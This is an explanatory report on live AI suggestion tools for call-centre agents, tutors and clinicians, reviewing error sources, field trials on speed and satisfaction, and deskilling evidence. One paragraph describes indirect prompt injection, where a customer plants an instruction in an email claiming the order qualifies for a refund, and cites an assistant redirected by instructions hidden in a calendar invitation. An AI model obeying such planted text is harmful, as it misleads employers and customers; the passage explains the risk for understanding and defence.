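# When AI prompts a person in live conversation: errors, responsibility and monitoring

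## How an AI suggestion reaches a customer, patient or pupil

In call centres, clinics, tutoring services and emergency lines, software now follows conversations as they happen and shows the human worker what to say or do next. Vendors usually sell this as "agent assist" or as a "copilot". A live suggestion is any wording, alert or proposed action that an AI shows to a human during a conversation but not to the other party, who hears or reads only what the human says or writes.

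In a hypothetical phone call, a customer asks a shop whether she can get a refund on headphones she bought 35 days ago. The shop cut its refund window from 45 days to 30 two months ago, but nobody corrected one of the help articles. A few seconds after she asks, an AI suggestion appears on the agent's screen: "Yes, the shop refunds purchases for 45 days." The agent vaguely remembers an email about refunds. He can read the suggestion out, put the customer on hold and check, or answer from memory, and he has perhaps three seconds before the silence gets awkward.

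Four parties have a stake in what the agent does. The agent is the speaker, the person who receives live suggestions and talks or writes to the other party. The customer is the listener, who in other settings is a patient, a caller or a pupil. The shop is the employer, which gives the speaker the tool, and the company that builds or sells the tool is the vendor. (The EU's AI Act calls the employer the deployer and the vendor the provider.) The arrangement is a human relay, meaning that the AI's output reaches the listener only through a speaker who can use, change or ignore it.

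### From the listener's words to the speaker's answer

The software works from text. In a chat it reads the messages, but on a phone call it must first transcribe speech, which is where the first errors occur. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 agents at a power-grid call centre in China. The agents liked the live transcript, and one used it alone to complete a call after his headset stopped playing the customer's voice. But the software often failed to transcribe strong accents and Cantonese correctly. It also confused homophones, transcribed phone numbers in pieces, and could stop 10 or 15 minutes into a half-hour call.

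*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) records the same problem in telecom and retail calls, where voice systems got names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses wrong, sometimes even after the customer had spelled a name out. Those systems talked to customers directly. In a human relay, the speaker has also heard the customer, so he has some chance of catching a garbled order number. A transcript that says "25 days" instead of "35 days" is harder to catch, because the card based on it will look normal.

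Next the software has to identify what the customer wants to know. *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce prototype for insurance sales calls. The prototype keeps the last 60 seconds of transcript and passes them to a large language model, which returns the question it has found (if any), a category such as pricing or claims, and a confidence score. With that design, if a customer gave her purchase date and then complained about the headphones for two minutes, the date would no longer be in the transcript passed to the model. *Redefining CX with Agentic AI* (Agrawal, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) describes a product called Minerva CQ, which keeps a running summary of the call instead. Minerva CQ also rewrites vague requests into searchable ones, so that "I want to get a travel plan" becomes "Which travel offers are available?"

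The system then searches the employer's documents. The Salesforce prototype matches keywords against a list of frequent questions and also has the language model write a database query. Searches like this return many irrelevant documents. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Airbnb, about 36% of the eight top-ranked documents were relevant to the case at first, and 41% were after the system was retrained on feedback from support agents.

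A relevant document can also be out of date, which caused the error in the refund call. *Agent Assist Safety* (Carter, 2026), a trade-press explainer, describes a typical case in which a new policy takes effect on Monday, the knowledge base is not updated until Friday, and thousands of conversations go off-policy in between. Carter gives no data, but the mechanism is fairly clear without any, because a search cannot find a rule that nobody has entered. Stores of ready-made answers can also go out of date, because an answer that once passed its checks will keep coming back until someone removes it. Minerva CQ answered about 7,000 queries from such a store over 10,000 calls, each in under half a second.

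A language model then writes the suggestion from the search results, a combination called retrieval-augmented generation. Its typical error is to invent a fact, such as a fee, deadline or exception that appears in none of the documents, in the same smooth wording as everything else. In the Airbnb work, reviewers checked drafts for factual accuracy and fit with policy. The drafts scored 0.851 out of 1 before the retraining and 0.882 after it. If the score is a share of drafts, roughly 12% were still wrong after retraining, though the figure does not separate inventions from outdated or misapplied rules.

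The model may also read text that the customer wrote. A customer could add a line to an email or attachment telling the software that the order qualifies for a refund, and the model might treat it as an instruction from the employer. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Carter reports that researchers have redirected an AI assistant with instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does not expect anyone to eliminate the problem. Carter extrapolates from this to call centres without a documented case, but the extrapolation seems reasonable given how much customer text these tools take in.

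The system has to do all of this while two people are talking. Qiu and colleagues put 20 test questions through their prototype and got answers in 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 25 to 65 seconds for sales staff who searched the same database by hand. The wait would be longer on a real call, because the 2.8 seconds covers only finding the question, searching and writing the answer. It excludes transcription and the 1.5-second pause the prototype uses to decide that someone has finished talking. A full document search in Minerva CQ took 5 to 9 seconds. By then many speakers will have started to answer, and a card that contradicts them will arrive mid-sentence.

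The suggestion usually appears as a card next to the transcript. The prototype's cards show the question, an answer of two to four sentences, the database source and a confidence score. In Cisco's contact-centre software, the agent clicks one button to ask for help and another to open a suggestion's source. In the refund call, opening the source would help only if the article carried a date. AI help can also come through an earpiece. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) describes headsets that help staff with their work rather than with what to tell the customer, by reciting recipes to restaurant staff and alerting managers to low stock.

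Carter objects that most of these displays give every suggestion the same button and visual weight, whether it is a friendlier phrase, a judgement that a customer qualifies for a refund, or the refund itself. The speaker therefore gets no sign that a suggestion has more serious consequences.

Finally, the speaker chooses whether and how to use the suggestion. In a chat, the software can record that choice. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied agents at Alibaba who could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. The agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats. Phone agents have no send button. Cisco tells them to check the suggestion and then put it in their own words, so they can leave out a qualification such as "in most cases", and a record of clicks will not show the omission.

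Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output too readily and to discount evidence against it, can also affect the agent here. If he reads out the 45-day card despite the email he half remembers, he makes a commission error, a mistake that comes from following a wrong suggestion. In an omission error, the speaker misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. The agent would make one if no card appeared and he promised the refund from memory because he took the blank screen to mean that nothing was wrong. Carter argues that targets for short calls make agents stop questioning what they see. This is plausible, but Carter gives no measurements.

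### Four kinds of help

The refund card is an example of full wording, text that the speaker can pass on unchanged. Airbnb's system also provides full wording. Zhao and colleagues tested it with 40 support agents on more than 5,000 cases. The agents saw two draft replies to a customer's message, marked which one they preferred and recorded whether they had adopted it. They worked on a messaging channel where customers expect an answer within hours, so unlike the agent in the refund call, they had time to read both drafts and look things up.

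A second kind of tool suggests a next step and leaves the wording to the speaker. When Minerva CQ identifies with high confidence what a caller wants, such as a correction to a bill, it shows the matching procedure and the actions to take. Agrawal and colleagues, who work for the vendor, report a live test at an unnamed client in which 50 agents worked with the tool and 50 without. In an Indian deployment, customers switch between Hindi and English and some agents cannot read Hindi, so the software translates the transcript into English before it shows any prompts. This translation is another step at which a date or a condition can change.

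AI software can sometimes carry out a step itself instead of only proposing it. Cisco's *Understand and manage AI-suggested actions* describes two modes. In the moderated mode, the software fills in a form and waits for the agent to correct or approve it. In the unmoderated mode, it carries out the action and then notifies the agent, so the action no longer passes through the agent, even though the agent is still doing the talking.

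An alert notifies the speaker that something about the listener or the conversation needs attention. In Copenhagen, software analysed emergency calls and warned dispatchers of a possible cardiac arrest. The power-grid centre in China had a simpler system that warned agents about a customer's tone. One agent said it relied on volume alone and often misclassified normal speech as a bad attitude. Most of the agents ignored it because they could hear whether a customer was angry. Qin and colleagues relied on the agents' accounts and had no logs of how often the warnings appeared or how often agents overrode them. Still, the case shows how an alert can fail without misleading anybody, because people who stop looking at it also miss its correct warnings.

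Finally, a checker stays silent until it suspects that the speaker has made an error. ContactBabel's *The Inner Circle Guide to AI-Enabled Agent Assistance* (2026) recommends this setting for experienced call-centre agents, with the software appearing only if the agent departs from the correct process or asks for help. In medicine, the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health uses a checker called AI Consult to review clinicians' decisions during a visit. Unlike an alert, which concerns the caller, a checker concerns the speaker's own work. In the refund call, it would let the agent answer first and interrupt only if he promised a refund that the rules forbid. It would need the right rules to do so. If it relied on the old article, it would stay silent, and the agent could not tell its silence from approval.

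### How this differs from a chatbot under human supervision

Many companies also run AI systems that talk to customers directly while an employee watches or stands by. Deloitte Digital's *The future of service is the story of now* (2026) calls these systems external-facing AI and those that assist employees internal-facing AI. A customer can encounter both in one session. On Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, for example, a chatbot takes the first questions, and customers it cannot help go on to a human agent, who may be reading AI suggestions.

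A supervised chatbot and a human relay differ in what happens when the human does nothing. The chatbot keeps talking, so the customer with the headphones would have her 45-day promise before any employee saw it, and the supervisor could only take it back. In a human relay, a suggestion reaches no one unless the speaker passes it on. The main safety argument for the relay is that a person has the chance to stop each wrong suggestion. The strength of this argument depends on how often people do stop them.

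The relay can also make the listener less likely to double-check the answer. Someone typing to a chatbot can guess that software wrote the reply, but ContactBabel notes that a caller is unlikely to realise that an AI is listening in. The customer in the refund call hears a shop employee tell her she has 45 days, and she has no reason to suspect that he got the number from a card three seconds earlier.

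### How common these tools are

The best recent figures come from industry surveys of customer service. ContactBabel's 2026 guide, sponsored by a vendor of agent-assistance software, found that 21% of the US businesses surveyed used AI to assist agents during calls. Another 72% planned to do so within two years, the highest share of planned adoption among the 14 applications listed. Such plans often slip, so the 21% is more reliable. In web chat, respondents reported that AI suggested replies to a human agent in 27% of conversations and handled 18% without a human. In email, they reported that AI suggested replies to an agent in 2% of cases.

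Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), an international consultancy survey, found that 54% of companies use AI in customer service. Of those, 55% use agent-assist tools by one of its counts and 44% use AI to support human staff by another, or between about 24% and 30% of all companies surveyed. Such figures depend heavily on how respondents interpret the question. In the previous year's edition, around 95% said they used AI in customer service, and Roland Berger attributes the fall to 54% mostly to a stricter idea of what counts as AI. A fair estimate for 2026 is that a fifth to a third of customer-service operations use AI to assist human staff. Neither survey measured how common live suggestions are among clinicians, tutors or emergency dispatchers.

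## What field trials found on speed, satisfaction and solved problems

Researchers have tested live suggestions in several workplaces by comparing speakers who had them with speakers who did not. Most of the trials found that suggestions save time and that speakers new to the job gain the most. Results on customer satisfaction are mixed, and the customer-service trials found little evidence that more customers get their problems solved. Much of this evidence comes from tools several generations behind the models on sale in late 2026.

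### Technical support with a GPT-3 tool

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which used data from 5,172 chat agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and about half of their chats concerned payroll, taxes or account access. The tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Its vendor had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best agents. The tool showed nothing when it had too little training data on a topic, and in a typical hour 30% to 40% of chats got no suggestion.

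The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, and it did not choose agents at random. Each agent needed a three-hour training session first, only two of the vendor's employees could run the sessions, and managers decided who went when. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change among agents who did not have it then. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between agents. Such differences existed, since agents who eventually got the tool solved 2.0 issues an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never got it. The results would still be misleading if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway. As a check, the researchers replaced each agent's start date with the date the tool first reached the agent's team, and the estimated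 gain was larger. A small randomised pilot also gave similar results.

With the tool, agents solved 15% more issues per hour, or 0.30 more on a base of 1.97. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, from 43 minutes. The share of chats that ended with a solution rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction did not move. (Some articles still quote a 14% gain among 5,179 agents, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in their 2023 draft.)

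The 15% rise in issues solved per hour came from agents handling more chats at roughly the same success rate. Issues solved per hour is the number of chats per hour multiplied by the share solved. Before the tool, that was 2.4 × 0.82, or about 1.97. The tool added 0.37 chats per hour, and 2.77 × 0.82 is about 2.27, which accounts for the whole gain. Agents handled more chats partly by serving more customers at once, since chats per hour rose by about 15% while chats became only 8.5% shorter. The figure for issues solved covers only some of the agents, because subcontractors did not consistently record whether chats ended in a solution.

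New agents gained the most. Those in their first month solved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. Agents with two months' experience using the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Less skilled agents also gained more than skilled ones. The lowest-ranked fifth solved 36% more issues per hour. The highest-ranked fifth solved no more per hour than before, and their customer satisfaction and the share of issues they solved fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the best agents had little to learn from a tool trained on chats like their own, and that it may have distracted them or led them to accept adequate replies when they could have written better ones.

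Agents saved the most time, 14%, on moderately rare topics, compared with about 10% on everyday payroll and account questions they already knew how to answer. They followed 38% of the suggestions on average. The fifth of agents who followed suggestions most often in their first month later gained close to 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for the fifth who followed them least often. This does not show that following more suggestions would help everyone, because the agents who got the best advice had the most reason to follow it.

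Customers also wrote more politely to agents who had the tool and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. These benefits matter in a job where, by industry estimates, 60% of staff leave each year. But the tool ran on GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than what vendors would use now. The trial is good evidence that suggestions can help beginners, but we can infer little from it about how large the benefit is today. A stronger model should produce better suggestions, though agents who have already learned to use ChatGPT on their own may gain less from them.

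### Suggested replies and the customer's mood

*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) describes a trial with a cleaner design and technology of about the same age. A company switched on AI-suggested replies for its chat agents at randomly chosen times during 2021 and told each agent only the day before. Every agent had the tool by the end, so at any moment the trial compared agents who had it with those still waiting. The data cover 256,934 conversations. The vendor did not update the model during the trial, which makes the results easier to interpret.

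In the experiment, which involved 138 agents, those with the tool answered customers' messages 22% faster, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. They also sent more messages, which a language model rated as more informative and especially as more empathetic. Customers' messages were more positive by the end of the chat. Newer agents again benefited more. Customers' mood clearly improved with agents who had been in the job for less than about six months, but the improvement with other agents was smaller and could have been chance.

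The effect of the suggestions depended heavily on why the customer had written. When customers wanted to cancel a subscription, the suggestions helped agents find out why and offer an alternative, and customers' mood improved notably. When customers complained about the same problem again, agents replied faster but customers' mood barely changed. The Harvard Business School AI Institute attributes this to recurring faults, such as failed deliveries, that an agent cannot fix by writing a better message. Very quick replies could even do harm when customers had just dealt with a failing chatbot, because they suspected that the human agent was also a bot. A longer delay improved their mood.

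Agents became slightly more likely to copy suggestions word for word as the day went on, by about one percentage point after 20 more conversations. Zhang and Narayandas think this may reflect fatigue. A more serious limit of the trial is that its main outcomes were reply speed and the tone of customers' messages, and a customer can thank an agent for an answer that later turns out to be wrong.

*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, by Zhang and Narayandas, found that AI improved the mood of agents at a meal-delivery company who worked only in chat, especially newer and weaker ones. AI worsened the mood of agents who also worked in other channels, apparently because the work without AI now felt harder by comparison.

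### Alibaba's randomised experiment

The largest trial of live suggestions took place on Taobao from January 23 to February 19, 2024. Alibaba randomly gave its AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Ni and colleagues compared the two groups using 2.56 million chats from those four weeks and the four weeks before, about refunds, exchanges and other problems with orders. Unlike the software company's support sessions, these chats averaged under eight minutes, and agents handled two or three at once.

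Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify the issue by 7.9% (about three seconds) and the length of the whole chat by 1.1% (about five seconds). Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and the share who gave one or two stars fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. The share of conversations after which the customer returned with the same problem within three days (the repeat-contact rate) did not change.

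Those figures measure the effect of access, or the intention-to-treat effect, averaged over every agent who had the assistant, including the 17.9% who never used it. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool needs this average because some agents may not use it. To estimate the effect of use, Ni and colleagues divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access produced. On days with ratings, access raised the share of chats in which an agent used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points. Dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives 0.184 points, the estimated gain in ratings if those agents went from using suggestions in no chats to using them in all. By the same method, use cut issue identification time by 27.6% and chat length by 4.1%, and still had no effect on repeat contacts.

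A simple comparison of users with non-users would have been misleading, because agents with lower ratings used the assistant more. The division avoids this problem, but it assumes that access changes results only through use. Ni and colleagues tested this assumption on agents who had the assistant but never used it. As expected, those agents did not identify issues any faster, but their ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points, almost exactly the gain among everyone with access. The researchers count the test as passed because the estimate cannot be distinguished from zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out the full effect either. The speed results are therefore more secure than the claim that using suggestions raised ratings.

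The trial detected no change in repeat contacts. About 38% of chats led to another contact within three days, and the sample was large enough to detect a change of roughly half a percentage point. Ni and colleagues plausibly attribute this to Alibaba's procedures, which determine what an agent may offer and which stayed the same. The assistant could help an agent see sooner that a customer wanted an exchange, but it could not authorise one that the rules did not allow.

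Over the month, agents sent suggestions unedited more and more often, while the share they edited first stayed about flat. Across the whole trial, they used an unedited suggestion in 17.1% of chats and an edited one in 4.4%. Unedited use may have grown because agents learned which suggestions they could trust or because they stopped reading them carefully, and click counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

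### Gains for weak performers and losses for strong ones

The average effect on ratings was small, but results differed greatly between agents. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial.

| Agents by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Own average rating, before and during | Estimated effect of access on rating | Estimated effect on repeat contacts |
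|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | 2.18 to 2.98 | +0.81 | none |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | 2.88 to 3.15 | +0.19 | none detectable |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | 3.27 to 3.41 | +0.08 | none detectable |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | 3.64 to 3.67 | none detectable | none detectable |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | 4.01 to 3.85 | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

Regression to the mean probably explains some of the assistant's apparent effect, which was to help the weakest agents enormously and make the best ones worse. Agents had only about 37 ratings each in the weeks that determined their group, and single ratings on Taobao vary widely. Some agents landed in the lowest fifth because they had a run of angry customers, and some reached the highest fifth through good luck. In the next month, the lowest group's ratings would tend to rise and the highest group's to fall even if nobody had AI.

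Ni and colleagues describe their analysis as comparing agents who had the assistant with agents in the same fifth who did not, which would cancel the problem out. But the controls they list cover each agent, each day and recent workload, and none of them accounts for ratings drifting differently in each fifth. The results also look like drift, because the lowest group's own average rating rose by 0.80 points, almost the same as the assistant's estimated effect of 0.81. The ratings of control agents in each fifth would show how much of the change would have happened without the assistant.

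Other measures do support the decline among top performers. In this group, using suggestions raised the share of customers who came back within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. Luck with ratings should affect that figure less, because Ni and colleagues did not use repeat contacts to form the groups. They argue that the assistant disrupted a routine that worked. Top performers who used it took 9% longer in total to reply. They also spent about 27% more time away in other chats, although the evidence for that increase is weak. The delays came later in the chat, after the stages the assistant helped with. About half of the time, the agents had left to diagnose or start on another customer's problem. An agent who saves a few seconds on the first answer may use them to open another chat, and then leave the first customer waiting for a refund confirmation.

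Other explanations fit less well. The suggestions matched the recorded issue about as often for top performers as for everyone else. Top performers also used fewer suggestions than the weakest agents did and took no longer to decide on them. They had no more simultaneous chats than comparable agents without the assistant. Ni and colleagues still present the disruption explanation as a conjecture, which seems right because the increase in time away could easily be due to chance.

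In the software-company trial, Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean and found that issues solved per hour rose at every skill level. They did not run that check on satisfaction or the share of issues solved, the measures that declined among the best agents. Their results by time in the job are more convincing, because grouping agents by hiring date does not cause regression to the mean. New agents gained most in that comparison too, and agents with over a year of experience had small declines in quality. It is therefore fairly safe to expect suggestions to help newcomers. A loss of quality among experts is plausible, but it is likely smaller than the Alibaba figures imply.

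### Tutoring and sales

The trial in *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) comes closer to measuring the benefit to the listener, because it tested whether pupils mastered the topic of their lesson. Pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to do so when their tutors had access to real-time guidance from a language model, and the gain was up to 9 points with lower-rated tutors. These are effects of access to the guidance, so they include tutors who seldom used it.

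Four points is a useful improvement for a tool that leaves the tutor in charge, but mastering one lesson's topic is a narrow outcome. The researchers estimate that a full year of tutoring with the tool might raise standardised test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which is very small. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation because they did not design the trial to measure year-end scores. Tutors found the guidance helpful but said its language did not always suit the pupil's grade. One advantage of having a tutor relay the guidance is that the tutor can simplify it first.

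Suggestions may help pupils more reliably than customers because a tutor who explains fractions better can resolve the pupil's difficulty, whereas an Alibaba agent who explains the refund rules better still has to apply them. This explanation is speculative because the trials differ in many other ways.

Weaker workers do not always benefit from AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents with or without help from a custom-built chatbot. Higher-skilled agents reported more motivation and freedom, while lower-skilled agents reported stress and lower morale. The review contrasts the sales trial with customer support, where the AI works alongside the agent throughout the conversation and can reduce a beginner's mental load. The trial had only 40 agents, so it supports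 little more than caution about generalising from customer support.

### When the AI talks and the human supervises

Alibaba also tested a supervised chatbot in an August 2024 experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats, reported by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI system that handled standard requests, while they answered all other customers themselves. The remaining workers answered all their customers without the AI system. Only 5.8% of all chats were simple enough to qualify for the AI.

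In those chats, the supervising workers' customers were served about a sixth faster and gave ratings 0.412 points lower. Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour. In the workers' other chats, ratings rose by 0.091 points, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare and switched between customers less. Across all chats, ratings did not change detectably.

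The supervisors could take over at any time, and monitoring software also prompted them to step in when it detected trouble. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of intervention with similar chats that a human had handled from the start.

| What happened in the chat | Share of chats the AI handled | Difference in rating | Difference in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software called in the human because the request was beyond the AI | 44.1% | none detectable | none detectable |
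| Software called in the human because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 percentage points |
| Human took over before the software called | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| AI finished without the human | 35.0% | −0.86 | none detectable |

When a worker took over a request the AI could not handle, the chat took about a fifth longer, but the customer was as satisfied as if a human had answered from the start. Takeovers went badly when the customer was frustrated. These tended to happen late in the chat, and workers then wrote fewer messages and did less to seek information or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers make less effort when a conversation seems beyond repair. Pay may also have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on chats they handled themselves but were paid by volume for chats that qualified for the AI.

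These comparisons are weaker than the randomised ones. Everyone in the frustrated group had become angry, and the researchers could match them to other customers only on characteristics such as the issue, the time of day and the worker's earlier performance. Angry customers give low ratings whoever answers them, so some of the 0.93-point gap would probably exist without any AI. Selection favours the chats that the AI finished alone, because nothing in them went wrong enough for the software or the supervisor to step in. But their ratings were still 0.86 points lower, with no detectable change in repeat contacts. Wang and colleagues conclude that customers probably disliked how the AI communicated rather than what it achieved.

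The two trials used different workers, kinds of request and AI systems, so comparing the drop of 0.412 points with the gain of 0.042 in the earlier Alibaba experiment does not show how much customers prefer a human relay, if they do. The results do fit the safety argument for the relay, since most takeovers of conversations with frustrated customers came too late to repair the damage.

### Why the measures disagree

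In these trials, employers could have reported a clear success or no improvement, depending on which measure they chose. At the software company, issues solved per hour rose by 15%, but satisfaction stayed flat. At Alibaba, ratings rose a little, but repeat contacts stayed flat. These results are compatible because each measure tracks a different outcome.

Issues solved per hour measures the agent's output. It rises if the agent answers faster or serves more people at once, even if each customer's chance of a solution stays the same. A customer who contacts the company once benefits from the agent helping more people only if this shortens the queue.

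Ratings measure how the conversation felt at the time. On Taobao, agents who used the assistant wrote more relative to the customer, while customers sent shorter messages, fewer pictures and more brief replies such as "yes" and "okay". This may well be a more pleasant way to get help, but it could also mean that customers agreed to a diagnosis before explaining what was wrong. The ratings can't distinguish between the two. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, a share the assistant did not change. In a survey that Alibaba ran five months later, more agents thought the assistant improved their speed than thought it improved their quality.

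Repeat contacts come closest to measuring whether a problem was solved, but they are a rough proxy. A customer who gives up counts as a success because they do not come back, while one who returns the next day to argue with a correct refusal counts as a failure. Repeat contacts also depend on things the agent does not control, such as whether a seller sends the replacement. Ni and colleagues counted returns within three days and Wang and colleagues within seven, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

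A wrong answer can even improve ratings and repeat-contact figures. Suppose the agent in the refund call wrongly tells the customer that she has 45 days to return her headphones. The call is short, she gives him five stars, and the company records a solved issue. She posts the headphones a few days later, and the shop refuses the refund the following week. If she then calls to complain, her call falls outside Alibaba's three-day window for repeat contacts. An agent who had told her the truth would have looked worse on all three measures. The customer-service trials did not count wrong statements to customers among their main outcomes, so a tool could do well on all of those outcomes while its errors kept reaching customers.

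## Whether workers learn from suggestions or lose skill

Agents who work faster with live suggestions may have learned from them or may just be passing them on. The field trials mostly measured agents while the tool was running, so their main results don't show which. Finding out requires observing what agents do when the tool stops.

Suppose a support agent's typical chat takes 40 minutes before she gets the tool and 35 minutes with it. Then the tool crashes. If her chats now take 37 minutes, she has learned something she can use without it. If they take 40 minutes, the tool sped up her work but she learned nothing lasting from it. If they take 43 minutes, she has lost some of the ability she had before, which researchers call deskilling.

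Comparing a beginner's unaided work with her own earlier work overstates what the tool taught her, because beginners improve anyway. In the trial by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, agents who never got the tool went from about 1.8 solved issues per hour to about 2.5 over their first eight to ten months. A beginner who starts with the tool could therefore lose no skill and do better unaided than in her first week, but still do worse than if she had learned the job without it.

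### What happened when the tool crashed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether agents had learned from the suggestions by looking at system outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from its usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Agents did not know an outage was coming, so it worked a little like a surprise test.

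The researchers used the vendor's reports on its largest outages to identify the affected periods. They compared chats from before agents had the tool with later chats, both when the system was working and during outages. They looked only at how long chats lasted, because they had no chat-by-chat record of whether agents solved the problem.

When the system was working, chats were about 10% to 15% shorter than the baseline. They shortened as soon as agents got the tool, then stayed at about that length. Chats were also about 15% to 25% shorter during outages, but only once agents had more experience with the tool. Agents who had used it for one month were not much faster than the baseline when it failed, but those who had used it for three months were. We would expect this pattern if agents were learning, because suggestions help immediately but skills take time to build.

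The results also depended on how often agents used the suggestions. Agents who followed many suggestions in their first month with the tool soon had much shorter chats, even during outages. Agents who followed few were no faster during outages, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learn by trying an unfamiliar approach and seeing how the customer reacts. For instance, an agent who never recaps a customer's problem might discover that customers like recaps only because a suggestion prompted him to give one.

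This difference makes it less likely that agents got faster only through experience, because those who ignored the suggestions were gaining experience too. But agents chose how many suggestions to follow, and those who followed the most may have been people who learn quickly from any source, including their manager's weekly coaching.

The size of the effect during outages is also suspicious. Taken literally, it means that agents who were used to the tool worked faster when it was broken than when it was running. This could be partly true, since reading suggestions takes time, but chance or an unusual mix of customers seems more likely. Outages were rare, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Agents who had logged in before a crash also sometimes kept their suggestions, so some of the "outage" chats may have had AI help.

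Finally, a shorter chat is not necessarily better. During an outage, an agent may finish sooner because she has lost her links to the technical documents and has nothing to check. The outage analysis is moderate evidence that agents learned from the suggestions to handle chats faster, and it gives no sign that they became slower without help. It cannot show whether their answers were right, or how they would have coped without the tool for a month.

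### Better English, with the tool running

The agents' writing also changed with the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had Gemini, Google's language model, score agents' messages from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand and how much they read like a native speaker's American English. (Filipino agents often wished customers "a blessed day", which is correct but unusual in the United States.) Scores were already high, mostly between 4.3 and 4.7 on both scales, but they rose further with the tool, especially for agents in the Philippines compared with those in the United States.

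Weaker agents also began to write more like strong ones. The researchers converted chats into lists of numbers representing their meaning and scored how similar they were, with 1 being identical. Among agents with the tool, the similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled agents' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61. This change is larger than it looks, because a high-skilled agent's own chats from before and after the tool scored only 0.67. Low-skilled agents changed their writing more than top performers did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since a change in what customers asked about could also have altered the text.

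None of this shows that agents' own English improved, because an agent who pastes in a fluent suggestion sends fluent English even if she writes poorly herself. The researchers could have tested agents' own English by scoring the messages they wrote during outages, but they measured fluency only across all chats.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then switched the software on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly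 28 years of experience on average.

The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and focused less without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when such software was running.

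Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that a heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

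Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the patients differed between the two periods in ways the adjustments may not fully account for. The study also lacked data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. The decline was larger at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean.

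The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations without AI a few months earlier, although chance could explain the gap. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. A rushed schedule or a change in patients could explain why detection was lower both with and without AI. So could deskilling, if the software only partly made up for less careful searching. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

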